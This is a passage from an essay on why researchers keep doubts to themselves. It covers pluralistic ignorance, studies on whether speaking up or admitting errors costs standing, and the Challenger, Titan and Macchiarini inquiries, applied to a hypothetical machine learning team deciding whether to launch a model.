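A boldness norm may have few sincere supporters. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately doubt something but each believes the others do not. Miller (2023) recounts an early example in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*. The psychologist Daniel Katz surveyed American students around 1930, and most White fraternity members told him they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to exclude them. Those in favour of admission were the majority but believed they were a minority.

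The same thing can happen among people in one room. Miller describes students who are lost in a lecture but don't ask a question for fear of looking stupid. Each sees that nobody else has raised a hand and concludes that the others are quiet because they understand, not because they are embarrassed too.

Pluralistic ignorance depends on people underestimating how often others hide their doubts. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague shares their doubt about an experiment, and the colleague says nothing. If people with doubts speak up only 10% of the time, the researcher should lower the estimate only to 47%. But a researcher who wrongly assumes that doubters speak up 90% of the time will lower it to 9%.

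A group's most talkative members can worsen people's misjudgments of what the group thinks. According to Miller, the most visible members of a group tend to be those who hold its distinctive values most strongly. A 1972 study at Vassar College, then known for its liberal politics, found that students overestimated how liberal their peers were. The study's author attributed this to a vocal minority of very liberal students and staff. In a research team known for its speed, the boldest members may likewise do much of the talking, and newcomers may assume everyone is as confident.

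In *Everybody but Me*, Munsch, Weaver and colleagues (2018) found that US workers thought their coworkers endorsed the competitive norms of masculinity-contest cultures more than they themselves did. This suggests pluralistic ignorance, because if people judged their coworkers accurately, workers' average endorsement across a whole workforce should roughly match the average they attribute to their coworkers. Munsch and colleagues argue that this misjudgement discourages people from criticising the norms, which then survive without much support.

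The gap may also exist because workers understated their own support for ruthless competition, which few people like to admit they admire, and were right about everyone else's. The contest norms also overlap with a boldness norm but are not identical to it. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *When Men Ally with Women* describes a study more closely related to speaking up, in which pluralistic ignorance made men much less willing to confront gender bias in science and engineering. That study measured what the men said they would do in eight imaginary situations.

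Pluralistic ignorance can't explain all silence about shared doubts, though. Most of the silent employees in Milliken and colleagues' interviews already believed that coworkers shared their concern, but they feared the reaction to raising it.

### Five silent witnesses

A serious flaw can go unreported even when several people notice it. Suppose five people notice one, and each independently speaks up with probability s. The chance that all five stay silent is (1 − s)⁵, which is 17% if s is 0.3. If a boldness norm lowers s to 0.1, the chance rises to 59%, and it would take 17 witnesses to bring it back down to 17%. These values of s are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real one in a machine learning team. The survey of trainees doesn't supply it either, because it counted people who had stayed silent at least once in a month, not the share of occasions on which they did.

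The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because members of a team share a lead and, as Knoll and colleagues found, tend to hold similar beliefs about when to speak. Suppose each witness speaks up with probability 0.5 in half of a company's teams (the open ones) and 0.1 in the other half (the guarded ones). The average is still 0.3, but all five witnesses stay silent 3% of the time in the open teams and 59% of the time in the guarded ones. The overall rate is 31%, nearly twice the first estimate. A company that knew only the average would underestimate how often flaws go unreported, and most of the unreported flaws would be in the guarded teams.

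Witnesses also take cues from one another. Miller cites research on bystanders, who are less likely to help a victim when others are present, partly because each takes the others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong. Okuyama and colleagues mention a small hospital study in which staff relied on one another to catch errors, which may have weakened their own sense of responsibility. In the extreme case, where everyone copies one person who speaks up with probability 0.3, the flaw stays hidden 70% of the time whether there are five witnesses or one.

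Colleagues can also encourage each other to speak, but not always early enough to prevent total silence. One person's warning may prompt the others to join in, which adds weight to it, but someone still has to speak first. The chance of total silence falls below 17% only if people become more willing to speak because nobody else has. They would need to know that the others had seen the flaw and kept quiet, and colleagues who are all trying to look confident give little sign of having seen it.

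## Whether raising a concern costs a person standing

People who keep a concern to themselves often expect that raising it would lower their standing, but they may be wrong. Psychologists have tested this by asking colleagues and managers to rate people who speak up. Other researchers have studied what happens to scientists who admit an error. None of these studies focused on machine learning teams, and some of the results conflict.

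### Ratings by colleagues and by managers

Weiss and Morrison (2019), in *Speaking up and moving up*, found that people who speak up gain status. McClean, Martin and colleagues (2018) found that people gain status from making suggestions but found no clear gain from giving warnings, according to Psych Safety's *The Social Consequences of Voice*. Burris (2012), in *The risks and rewards of speaking up*, found that managers think less of employees who challenge existing practice. Smith, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) found that leaders also give such employees less power, according to NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line*.

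| Paper | Participants | Who judged | Compared with | Result for the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and Morrison | Employees in a survey, and two experiments | Coworkers, and participants in the experiments | People who spoke up less or not at all | Higher status |
| McClean and colleagues | 174 cadets from 36 teams, and 196 online participants | Teammates, and the online participants | Cadets who spoke up less | Higher status for suggestions (coefficient 0.17), unclear for warnings (0.10) |
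| Burris | 281 restaurants, 45 students and professionals, and 51 student teams | Managers, and people playing managers | People who defended existing practice | Lower performance ratings |
| Smith and colleagues | 315 leader–employee pairs in China, and 528 US adults | Leaders, and people playing leaders | People who challenged less, or who supported the leader | Less power |

In experiments by Weiss and Morrison, employees who raised a concern or challenged a superior's view gained more status than those who did not, according to a passage quoted in *Does Speaking Up Help or Harm Your Career?* (Roberto, 2019). Weiss and Morrison define status as prestige, respect and esteem in the eyes of others, which is close to the standing at issue here. Speakers seemed more confident and competent in all three studies, and more helpful in two. But Weiss and Morrison count suggestions, concerns and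 opinions together as voice, so the overall gain may not apply equally to warnings.

McClean and colleagues distinguished suggestions from warnings in a study of cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who were preparing for a military skills competition. Cadets reported how often they spoke up, and teammates rated one another's status. Afterwards, each cadet ranked the others as future team leaders. Cadets who made more suggestions had higher status and, through it, ranked higher. The coefficient for warnings was smaller and could have arisen by chance (p = 0.07).

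The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.21, so cadets who gave more warnings probably gained a little status or none. This is not evidence that warnings lowered their status. The difference between the two coefficients is also small enough to be due to chance. An ambitious cadet might still have preferred to make suggestions, since their link to higher status was clearer.

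That benefit went to men. The coefficient for suggestions was 0.47 among men and −0.08 among women, the latter indistinguishable from zero. In the experiment, online participants heard a member of an insurance sales team, called Eric or Erica, either propose a new sales script or ask the team to drop the current one. Eric got a higher status rating than Erica for the proposal (3.95 against 3.58), but their ratings for the warning about the current script did not clearly differ. These results suggest that women gain less than men from offering ideas, but not that they lose more by giving warnings.

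Burris's managers were harsher than the cadets. He distinguished challenging voice, which aims to change accepted practice, from supportive voice, which defends it. In the restaurants, managers rated challengers as poorer performers. Those ratings could have been accurate, since weaker employees may have more to complain about, but an experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. According to Institute for PR's *Upward Communication*, 45 business students and professionals read about an employee who spoke up in one of the two ways. They judged the challenger less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. Leaders of student teams planning supplies for a small chain of bookshops also gave lower ratings to members who challenged more.

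These papers conflict partly because they compared different groups. Weiss and Morrison compared people who spoke up with people who didn't, while Burris compared challengers with people who defended the status quo. The junior researcher in the launch example is choosing between reporting the cut-short test and saying nothing, so Burris's results do not show that saying nothing would earn a better rating. Smith and colleagues come closer to that choice, because some of their participants read about an employee who challenged a lot and others about one who challenged little. Leaders still gave less power to challengers, whom they saw as a threat to their leadership.

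The rest of the conflict probably comes from who was judging. A colleague loses little when someone criticises the boss's plan, and may be glad of the criticism, but the boss has a plan to defend. If so, the same warning could raise a researcher's prestige among peers and lower their next performance rating. This is an inference from separate studies, but it would explain why people can admire a colleague for speaking up and still decide not to do it themselves.

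Some challengers escaped the penalty. Smith and colleagues found that leaders did not feel threatened by employees who also helped them a great deal, for instance with a heavy workload. A good relationship alone may not be enough. Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* describes a study in which leaders were no more receptive to warnings from employees they felt close to, though the researchers had expected them to be. A new hire who finds a serious flaw in their first month has had little time to earn protection by helping their leader.

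A risk disclosure also isn't always a challenge in Burris's sense. If company policy requires a full set of attempts in every capability test, a junior researcher who asks for them is defending existing practice, though a team lead who wants to launch on Thursday may still see the request as a challenge.

### Admitting one's own error

Researchers who report a flaw in their own work give colleagues a reason to doubt their ability, though they don't threaten anyone's authority. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine that another laboratory had repeated a study and failed to find the same effect. About half imagined that the original study was their own, and the rest that it was someone else's. In the scenario, the original author then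 either admitted online to having apparently been wrong or insisted that the effect was real. Participants rated the damage to the author's reputation from 1 to 5.

Scientists who imagined their own study failing expected an average damage of 2.87, while those judging someone else gave an average of 2.24. The gap is about one standard deviation, and Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the harm. But the first group predicted what "other scientists" would think, whereas the second group said what they themselves would think. People may describe themselves as more forgiving than they are, in which case the first group could have been more accurate.

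The results on admission don't have this problem because they compare answers to the same questions. Scientists judging someone else rated the damage at 2.09 if the author admitted being wrong and 2.38 if not, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Those imagining their own failure expected admission to make almost no difference (2.85 against 2.90). Many participants came from Twitter, where supporters of replication may have been overrepresented, so other scientists may value admission less.

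In this scenario, another laboratory had already exposed the failure. A researcher who finds a bug that nobody else knows about can also keep quiet. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) came closer to that situation in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*. They asked 4,786 US adults to rate a researcher who had published an interesting result, and then to rate the researcher again after each of several things that might happen next. The table gives some of the changes in ratings, in standard deviations.

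| What happened next | Perceived ability | Perceived ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher confirmed the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| The researcher failed to repeat it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| The researcher failed to repeat it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| The researcher moved on to other questions | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing one's own failure helped perceived ability about as much as having the result confirmed did, and helped perceived ethics more. A sample of 313 psychology researchers gave broadly similar answers, though they were more forgiving of someone who moved on.

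The penalties for hiding a failure are harder to apply to real life, because survey respondents knew what the researcher had hidden. Colleagues seldom learn that someone reran an experiment, got a worse result and didn't report it. Moving on after publication is also quite ordinary, yet ratings fell by up to half a standard deviation when respondents read about it. A fairer comparison is with the researcher's original rating, which someone who successfully hid the failure would keep. Researchers who published the failure were still rated higher than that.

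Ratings fell slightly to moderately when another researcher discovered the failure, particularly if the original author criticised the new study. They rose if the author agreed that the result might be wrong or investigated the discrepancy. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites the survey as a sign that researchers' worries about failed replications may be well founded. Admitting a possible error could still help, because a good response can repair the damage from a failed replication.

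The public seems to react similarly. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reported two studies, with 702 participants in total, in which people trusted researchers more if they criticised their own work. The second study suggested that this was largely because people lowered their trust in researchers who did not criticise themselves. Admitting an error may therefore mainly prevent a loss of trust.

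But respect doesn't necessarily lead to a job. Ebersole and colleagues also asked people to compare a scientist whose results were "boring but certain" with one whose results were "exciting but uncertain". More researchers thought the boring scientist was better and more ethical, but by wide margins they expected the exciting one to get a job, keep it and receive more acclaim. They may have been right about hiring, or each may have underestimated how much the others value certainty (pluralistic ignorance). Even if nobody disapproves, correcting old work takes time away from new work, as *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* points out.

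### Reputations after a retraction

These studies all rely on what people say they would think, whereas citations record what scientists actually did. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) used citations in *The Retraction Penalty* to study what happened to scientists' earlier papers after a journal retracted, or formally withdrew, one of their articles. They followed about 45,000 such papers by 1,737 authors and compared each with papers in the same field that had received similar numbers of citations until the retraction.

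Lu and colleagues found that citations to each of the authors' earlier papers were 12.5% lower five or more years after a retraction if the authors had not reported the problem themselves, but found no significant loss if they had. The retracted article lost more than 80% of its citations in both cases, so scientists abandoned the faulty result but kept using the other work of authors who had reported the problem.

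Confession itself may not be what protects a reputation, because authors may be more willing to report innocent errors, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, and the type of error matters a lot. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, examined 376 US medical faculty with a retracted paper. Citations to their earlier work in other subfields fell by 10% on average, and by almost 20% in clear cases of misconduct. Eminent scientists suffered more than others after misconduct, but not after honest mistakes.

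Azoulay and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Let r be the probability, in colleagues' eyes, that a scientist is reliable. Let α be the number of times more often unreliable scientists have retractions than reliable ones do. After a retraction, the probability becomes

r / (r + (1 − r)α).

If r starts at 0.8 and α is 4, r falls to 0.5. If α is 1.2, because careful people make that sort of mistake nearly as often as careless people do, r falls only to 0.77.

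Their model assumes that α is at least 1, which makes sense for retractions. For corrections that a researcher volunteers inside a team, α could be lower. Suppose careful researchers check their work so much more often that they report twice as many of their own bugs as careless ones. Then α is 0.5, and reporting a bug raises r from 0.8 to 0.89. In Prendergast and Stole's model, a late correction makes a researcher look less able, but that model leaves out skill at checking.

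A modest average loss of standing can also hide a severe one for junior people. Azoulay and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Jin and others that compared senior and junior coauthors on the same retracted paper. The senior coauthors were mostly unharmed, while the junior ones often suffered severely and sometimes lost their careers. The study excluded self-reported errors, so it mainly shows the danger of waiting for someone else to find the problem.

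Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, matched 2,743 scientists who had papers retracted with similar scientists and found that those with retractions stopped publishing earlier. They were especially likely to stop around the time of the retraction if they were within three years of their first publication. They were also more likely to stop then if the retraction was for misconduct or plagiarism than if it was for a mistake.

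Authors who kept publishing after a retraction retained and gained more collaborators than matched authors did. Sharma and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, similarly found that stigma rarely affected the collaborations of retracted authors. But counting collaborators only for authors who kept publishing leaves out those whose careers ended, so it can make a retraction look less harmful than it was.

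### Whether information would be enough

The right remedy depends on whether the penalty researchers expect is real. Under the decision rule, a researcher stays silent if the expected good from speaking (p × B) is 30 and the expected penalty (C) is 40. If the true penalty is 15, accurate information about how colleagues react could be enough to make the researcher speak. If it is 40, the same information would only confirm that silence is prudent, and the company would have to change how it rewards people.

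Fear of losing standing is probably exaggerated in some cases and accurate in others. Scientists seem too pessimistic about how their peers will react to an admitted mistake, so telling them how peers actually react might help. But the managers in Burris's studies did give challengers lower ratings. If managers keep rating people this way, telling junior staff that speaking up is safe could persuade them to accept a penalty they had correctly foreseen.

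A company could find out whether the fear of raising concerns is justified by comparing the later ratings, promotions and projects of people who raised them with those of similar colleagues who did not. If the two groups did equally well, publishing the comparison would take little effort and might reassure people.

### Teams that admire dissent

One objection to this claim is that a team that admires boldness should also admire people who raise concerns, since it takes boldness to tell a popular team lead that the evidence for a launch is worthless. Weiss and Morrison's results support this objection, because people who spoke up gained status partly by seeming confident. Sijbom and Koen found that people more willing to take risks reported slightly more warnings, which also fits the objection.

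The objection is most convincing when the dissenter can sound certain. In the launch example, the junior researcher can state that test questions appear in the training data, but can say only that nobody knows what the model can do, because the other test was cut short. If colleagues reward dissent for its confidence, they may hear about the leaked questions but not about the shortened test. Or the researcher may claim that the model is dangerous, which goes beyond the evidence and will be embarrassing if the full test finds nothing.

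Colleagues may also admire dissent only when it favours taking more risk. A team could celebrate an engineer who defied a cautious review committee and still look down on one who disclosed a risk by asking for another week of testing.

Researchers could test whether a team admires people who give warnings by recording concerns as people raise them and measuring each member's standing before and after. This would be better evidence than finding a respected critic who turned out to be right, because colleagues' respect for that critic may depend on knowing the outcome. To measure standing, researchers could ask whose advice others seek and check who gets the next important project. They would need ratings from the team lead as well as from peers, and they would need to compare people who spoke up with people who noticed the same problem and kept quiet. A company could make that comparison possible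 by planting harmless flaws in practice experiments and privately asking everyone afterwards what they had seen.

The most informative cases would be tentative warnings from junior members, including warnings that turned out to be wrong. If the people who gave them kept their standing, the objection would hold for that team. If they lost standing whenever they raised a false alarm, others would learn to wait until they were certain, as the surgical residents did before calling for help.

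## What decision-makers do with warnings: lessons from engineering and surgery

Even when a researcher speaks up, the people in charge may discount the warning. Employee surveys are of little help in studying this, since employees often never learn why a manager set their warning aside. Official inquiries into disasters are more useful, because investigators can question the people who received a warning as well as those who gave it. The cases here concern a space shuttle, a submersible and a surgeon, and none of the evidence comes from machine learning teams.

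### Challenger and the burden of proof

On 28 January 1986, NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. O-rings, which sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets, had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised waiting for warmer weather. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces how that advice became a recommendation to launch.

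At about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time on 27 January, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol's plant in Utah, heard the forecast and called the engineers together. He then phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site in Florida. McDonald told him to involve Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, and said that engineers, not programme managers, should make the decision.

At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol explained its worry by telephone to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. On the call, Marshall manager Judson Lovingood heard a recommendation to delay the launch, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested alerting the managers above them, but Reinartz decided not to.

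A second call began at 8:45 p.m., after Thiokol had faxed its charts. The engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that a cold O-ring is harder and slower to seal, and later compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), had left jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had passed the first ring. Someone objected that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. He had been trying to get the relevant data since October, and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and Lund then recommended not launching below 53°F.

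Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice. George Hardy of Marshall said the advice appalled him, though he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. He later told the Commission that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the rule might have prevented NASA from launching until April.

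At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch again. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, but stopped when he realised he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot and also gave up. The managers had technical arguments of their own, including tests in which a badly cut ring still sealed. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody did.

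Lund had changed his mind within an hour, with hardly any new data. He told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice until several days later that the burden of proof had been reversed. Boisjoly described the reversal in much the same way.

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineers put the chance of a seal failing somewhere between 1% and 30%. NASA would wait if it needed evidence that the chance was below 0.1% before launching, but it would launch if it needed evidence that the chance was above 95% before canceling. The managers and engineers could therefore agree about the evidence and still reach opposite decisions. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed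 out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held.

A norm of boldness could make this reversal easier, since a team that admires speed may expect anyone who wants a delay to justify it. A manager who asks the junior researcher in the launch example to show that the model is dangerous also reverses the burden of proof, and the researcher can't show this with a test that stopped early.

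The warning also shrank as it moved up the hierarchy.

| Person | Position | What he knew before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Managers at Marshall | Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and its managers had reversed this |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had objected, but the matter was settled |
| Arnold Aldrich | Head of the shuttle programme | Bad weather might delay recovery of the used boosters |
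| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight at NASA | Nothing about Thiokol's objections |

Mulloy spoke to Aldrich late that night about the recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. He still maintained afterwards that the question belonged at his own level and broke no launch rule. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the flight. Officials have an obvious reason to say such things after an accident, but Moore and Aldrich certainly could not weigh a warning they never received. (After NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators recommended an engineering authority separate from programme management, as Space Insider notes in *Navigating Organizational Pressures Could Reduce Future Spaceflight Accidents, Study Suggests*.)

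### Whether daring explains the launch

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Many people took this to mean that the managers knowingly risked lives, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed after spending years on the records. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) describes the "amoral calculator", a decision-maker who deliberately does wrong or causes harm because self-interest, economics or politics has distorted their weighing of costs and benefits. Her 1996 book on Challenger rejects that explanation of the launch. According to a summary by Psych Safety, she found that the managers broke no rules and did not believe they were risking the crew.

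Vaughan's explanation is the normalisation of deviance, in which people accept one small departure from what they expected, then another, until the departures seem normal. Each time an O-ring came back damaged, engineers worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk, as Columbia Magazine recounts in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that behaviour outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

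Much of the official record supports her. Since 1982 NASA had listed the O-rings as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after the main seal in another joint failed, Mulloy imposed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. By then NASA's booster managers no longer classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so they left it out of the anomaly reports they sent to Aldrich. The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

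If Vaughan is right, Challenger is poor evidence that a boldness norm suppresses warnings, because the managers in her account were following accepted practice, not trying to look bold. But normalisation explains Mulloy's behaviour better than Lund's. Thiokol's engineers had tolerated the same ring damage for years and still opposed this launch, and Lund agreed with them until NASA, their customer, objected. Mason said that NASA's comments made little difference to him, but Lund recalled that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed. Customer pressure seems to explain Lund's change of position better, and it would affect a timid supplier at least as much as a bold one.

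### Titan and the people who left

Boldness was much more evident at OceanGate, the American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in an experimental submersible called Titan. Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, told an interviewer in 2021 that he wanted to be remembered as an innovator and had broken some rules to build the vessel. In June 2023 Titan imploded during a dive, killing Rush and four others. The U.S. Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation published its findings on 5 August 2025 (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025).

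The investigators named OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering protocols for safety, testing and maintenance as the primary cause, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*. They also blamed Rush himself, who had ignored repeated warnings about the danger, writes Deliso (2025) in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*. The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* reports that investigators repeatedly cited a culture of playing down, ignoring and even falsifying safety information, partly to improve the company's reputation.

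OceanGate also got rid of people who objected. In 2018 it dismissed David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, after he reported safety problems with Titan. Investigators found that the company used firings of senior staff, and the threat of more, to discourage others from raising concerns. Bahgat (2025) quotes their description of this as "intimidation tactics" in *OceanGate's Titan sub implosion was preventable*.

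Dismissing an objector changes who is left to report the next problem. Suppose five people see a flaw. Two are outspoken and would each report it with probability 0.7, and the other three would each report it with probability 0.05. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.3² × 0.95³, or about 8%. If the company replaces the two outspoken people with quiet ones, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%, even if nobody who stayed has become more afraid. The leader then hears fewer objections and may sincerely conclude that the experts now agree.

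A team can become less cautious without firing anyone. A researcher who tires of hearing that caution is for other companies may find another job, and the team may recruit someone who likes its reputation for speed. Nobody would count either event as suppressing a warning.

OceanGate is an imperfect test of the claim about prestige, however, because Rush had the power to punish employees as well as admirers, and employees who fear dismissal may stay silent whether or not they admire their boss. His death is evidence against the simple explanation that he passed on to others a risk he wouldn't take himself. He seems to have believed in his vessel, and risking his life in it did not make him heed the warnings. The investigators also criticised the lack of domestic and international rules for such vessels, which meant that few outsiders were able to stop him.

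### Macchiarini and the doctors who reported him

The surgeon Paolo Macchiarini had less need to make threats, because powerful people admired him. In June 2011, at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, he performed the world's first transplant of a synthetic windpipe prepared with bone marrow cells. The patient died 30 months later, following severe complications. Macchiarini gave synthetic windpipes to two more patients there. One died four months after the operation, from an unknown cause, and the other spent years in hospital.

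Two independent inquiries followed. Region Stockholm's *The Macchiarini case* (2016) covers the hospital, and *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case* (Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg, 2016) covers the university, Karolinska Institutet (KI), which employed Macchiarini jointly with the hospital.

His reputation protected him from the start. Heckscher and colleagues found that KI had received remarkably negative references before it hired him, including doubts about his research and a report of falsehoods in his CV. Nobody passed their contents on to the recruitment committee. KI's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, was so active in the recruitment that the head of the department thought the decision was already made. At the hospital, his technical skill in a "test operation" impressed future colleagues, but most of the criticism from his former hospitals was about which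 patients he chose to operate on.

Specialists from several fields met before the first two patients' transplants, but according to Region Stockholm, they did not discuss the strength of the scientific evidence or the possible risks. Nobody had tested Macchiarini's combination of synthetic material, cells and growth-stimulating drugs in whole animals. Region Stockholm thinks a bandwagon effect may have kept colleagues from asking critical questions, because it seemed important to be part of the star surgeon's project once it was under way. The hospital was also so competitive that staff were wary of openly criticising their superiors. An overly positive account of the first patient's progress may have discouraged anyone from questioning the later transplants.

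In August 2014 four doctors at the hospital reported Macchiarini to KI for research misconduct. They had found discrepancies between a paper he published in *The Lancet* and the patients' medical records. Research Professional News' *Karolinska surgeon found guilty of misconduct* (2015) reports that an external reviewer largely agreed with them and found a "systematic misrepresentation" of data. The vice-chancellor at the time nevertheless cleared Macchiarini in August 2015. He relied on new material in Macchiarini's defence, and Heckscher and colleagues criticise him for not asking the reviewer about it.

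Meanwhile, the doctors came under suspicion, with attention focusing first on whether they had opened the medical records unlawfully. Region Stockholm says people could see this focus as a repressive measure against staff who point out wrongdoing. Detert and Edmondson found that many employees believe they need solid data before they speak. These doctors had solid data, but the way they had obtained it gave others grounds to accuse them.

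KI dismissed Macchiarini in March 2016, after a television documentary had exposed the affair. In 2018 it found seven researchers, including one of the doctors who had reported him, guilty of misconduct over six of his papers, according to For Better Science (2018), a blog on research integrity. That finding may have been fair, since someone can share the blame for a flawed project and still be right to report it. But people who worked on a project often know the most about its flaws, so punishing them alongside everyone else gives them a strong reason to keep quiet.

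KI and the hospital responded differently to Macchiarini. KI wanted to recruit outstanding researchers, while the hospital's management preferred gradual improvement and was less enthusiastic about him. The hospital stopped his transplants in 2013 and let his contract end that November, despite pressure from KI to extend it. KI extended his university contract that year without any real evaluation, using a description of his work that he had written himself. This comparison suggests that admiration for a star makes managers discount warnings. But the hospital may also have acted sooner because its staff saw the patients directly and so had better information.

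### How luck builds a reputation

When a decision-maker ignores a warning, disaster usually does not follow. The O-ring damage on earlier shuttle flights was a series of near misses, which could have caused harm and by luck did not. The 24 successful flights Mulloy cited were weak evidence of safety, because even if each launch had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 in a row would succeed 38% of the time.

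In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had participants rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss, in which the manager was lucky to avoid failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. This was true of students and of NASA employees and contractors.

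In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley told some people about earlier near misses, then asked everyone to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who knew about the near misses were more likely to choose the riskier one. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely. Asking managers to estimate the odds of failure may therefore not reveal that a run of luck has made them complacent.

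*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found a similar pattern in decisions about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. However, it also found that people became more careful if they saw a near miss as a disaster that had almost happened rather than one that had been avoided.

An example with invented numbers shows what an observer loses by counting near misses as successes. A careful team lead and a bold one each release ten models, with these chances for every release:

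| Outcome | Careful lead | Bold lead |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 95% | 75% |
| Near miss | 4% | 20% |
| Disaster | 1% | 5% |

The careful lead has a 90% chance of getting through all ten releases without a disaster, and the bold lead has a 60% chance. Suppose an observer who doesn't know which lead they are watching sees ten releases with two near misses and no disaster. The chance that this is the bold lead falls from 50% to 40% if the observer counts the near misses as successes, but rises to 79% if the observer takes them into account.

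If a company has 50 bold leads and 50 careful ones, about 30 of the bold leads will finish without a disaster, probably sooner than the careful ones. If the company promotes people for speed and a clean record, it will promote many of these 30. They will reach senior positions having overruled warnings and seen nothing bad happen, so they may take the next warning less seriously. The people who gave the earlier warnings will look like worriers. Dillon similarly warns that managers who ignore near-miss data may inadvertently reward risky behaviour, and that the risk-taking compounds over time.

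The idea that luck can earn someone a reputation for boldness is an inference. Dillon and Tinsley's participants judged how well a manager had done, not how much they admired the manager's daring, and they read about one mission instead of working with someone for years. A colleague who had warned about the flaw might remember it and be less impressed.

### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Inquiries begin after a disaster, so investigators rarely study teams that ignored a warning and had no disaster. They also miss projects that managers cancelled because of a mistaken warning. This makes it hard to judge from inquiries how dangerous it is to ignore a warning.

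Suppose investigators examine five disasters among 1,000 launches and find that managers had overruled an objection before three of them. That looks damning, but two very different companies could have produced the same five disasters:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Launches over an objection | 150 | 600 |
| Disasters among these | 3 (2%) | 3 (0.5%) |
| Launches without an objection | 850 | 400 |
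| Disasters among these | 2 (0.2%) | 2 (0.5%) |

In company A, a disaster is more than eight times as likely when engineers object, so managers should take an objection very seriously. In company B, engineers object to most launches, and their objections are no help in predicting disasters. The investigators cannot tell the companies apart because they differ only in how often engineers objected before launches that went well. Mulloy testified that Marshall worked through many problems that it never mentioned to Aldrich or Moore. Presumably most of those problems did no harm, and no commission asked who had objected.

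The cases cannot show that boldness makes disasters more likely. Rush and Macchiarini were both bold, but so are many founders and surgeons whose projects succeed, and cautious organisations have accidents too. Knowing the outcome also changes how investigators read the evidence. Region Stockholm recognised this and tried to judge each decision by what people knew at the time, but it is hard to read a reference letter from 2010 without thinking of what later happened to the patients.

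Inquiries are better at showing how a warning failed than how often warnings fail. The testimony about Lund's change of mind would be informative even if Challenger had landed safely, because it explains how a group of managers reversed their recommendation, but it cannot show how often such reversals happen.

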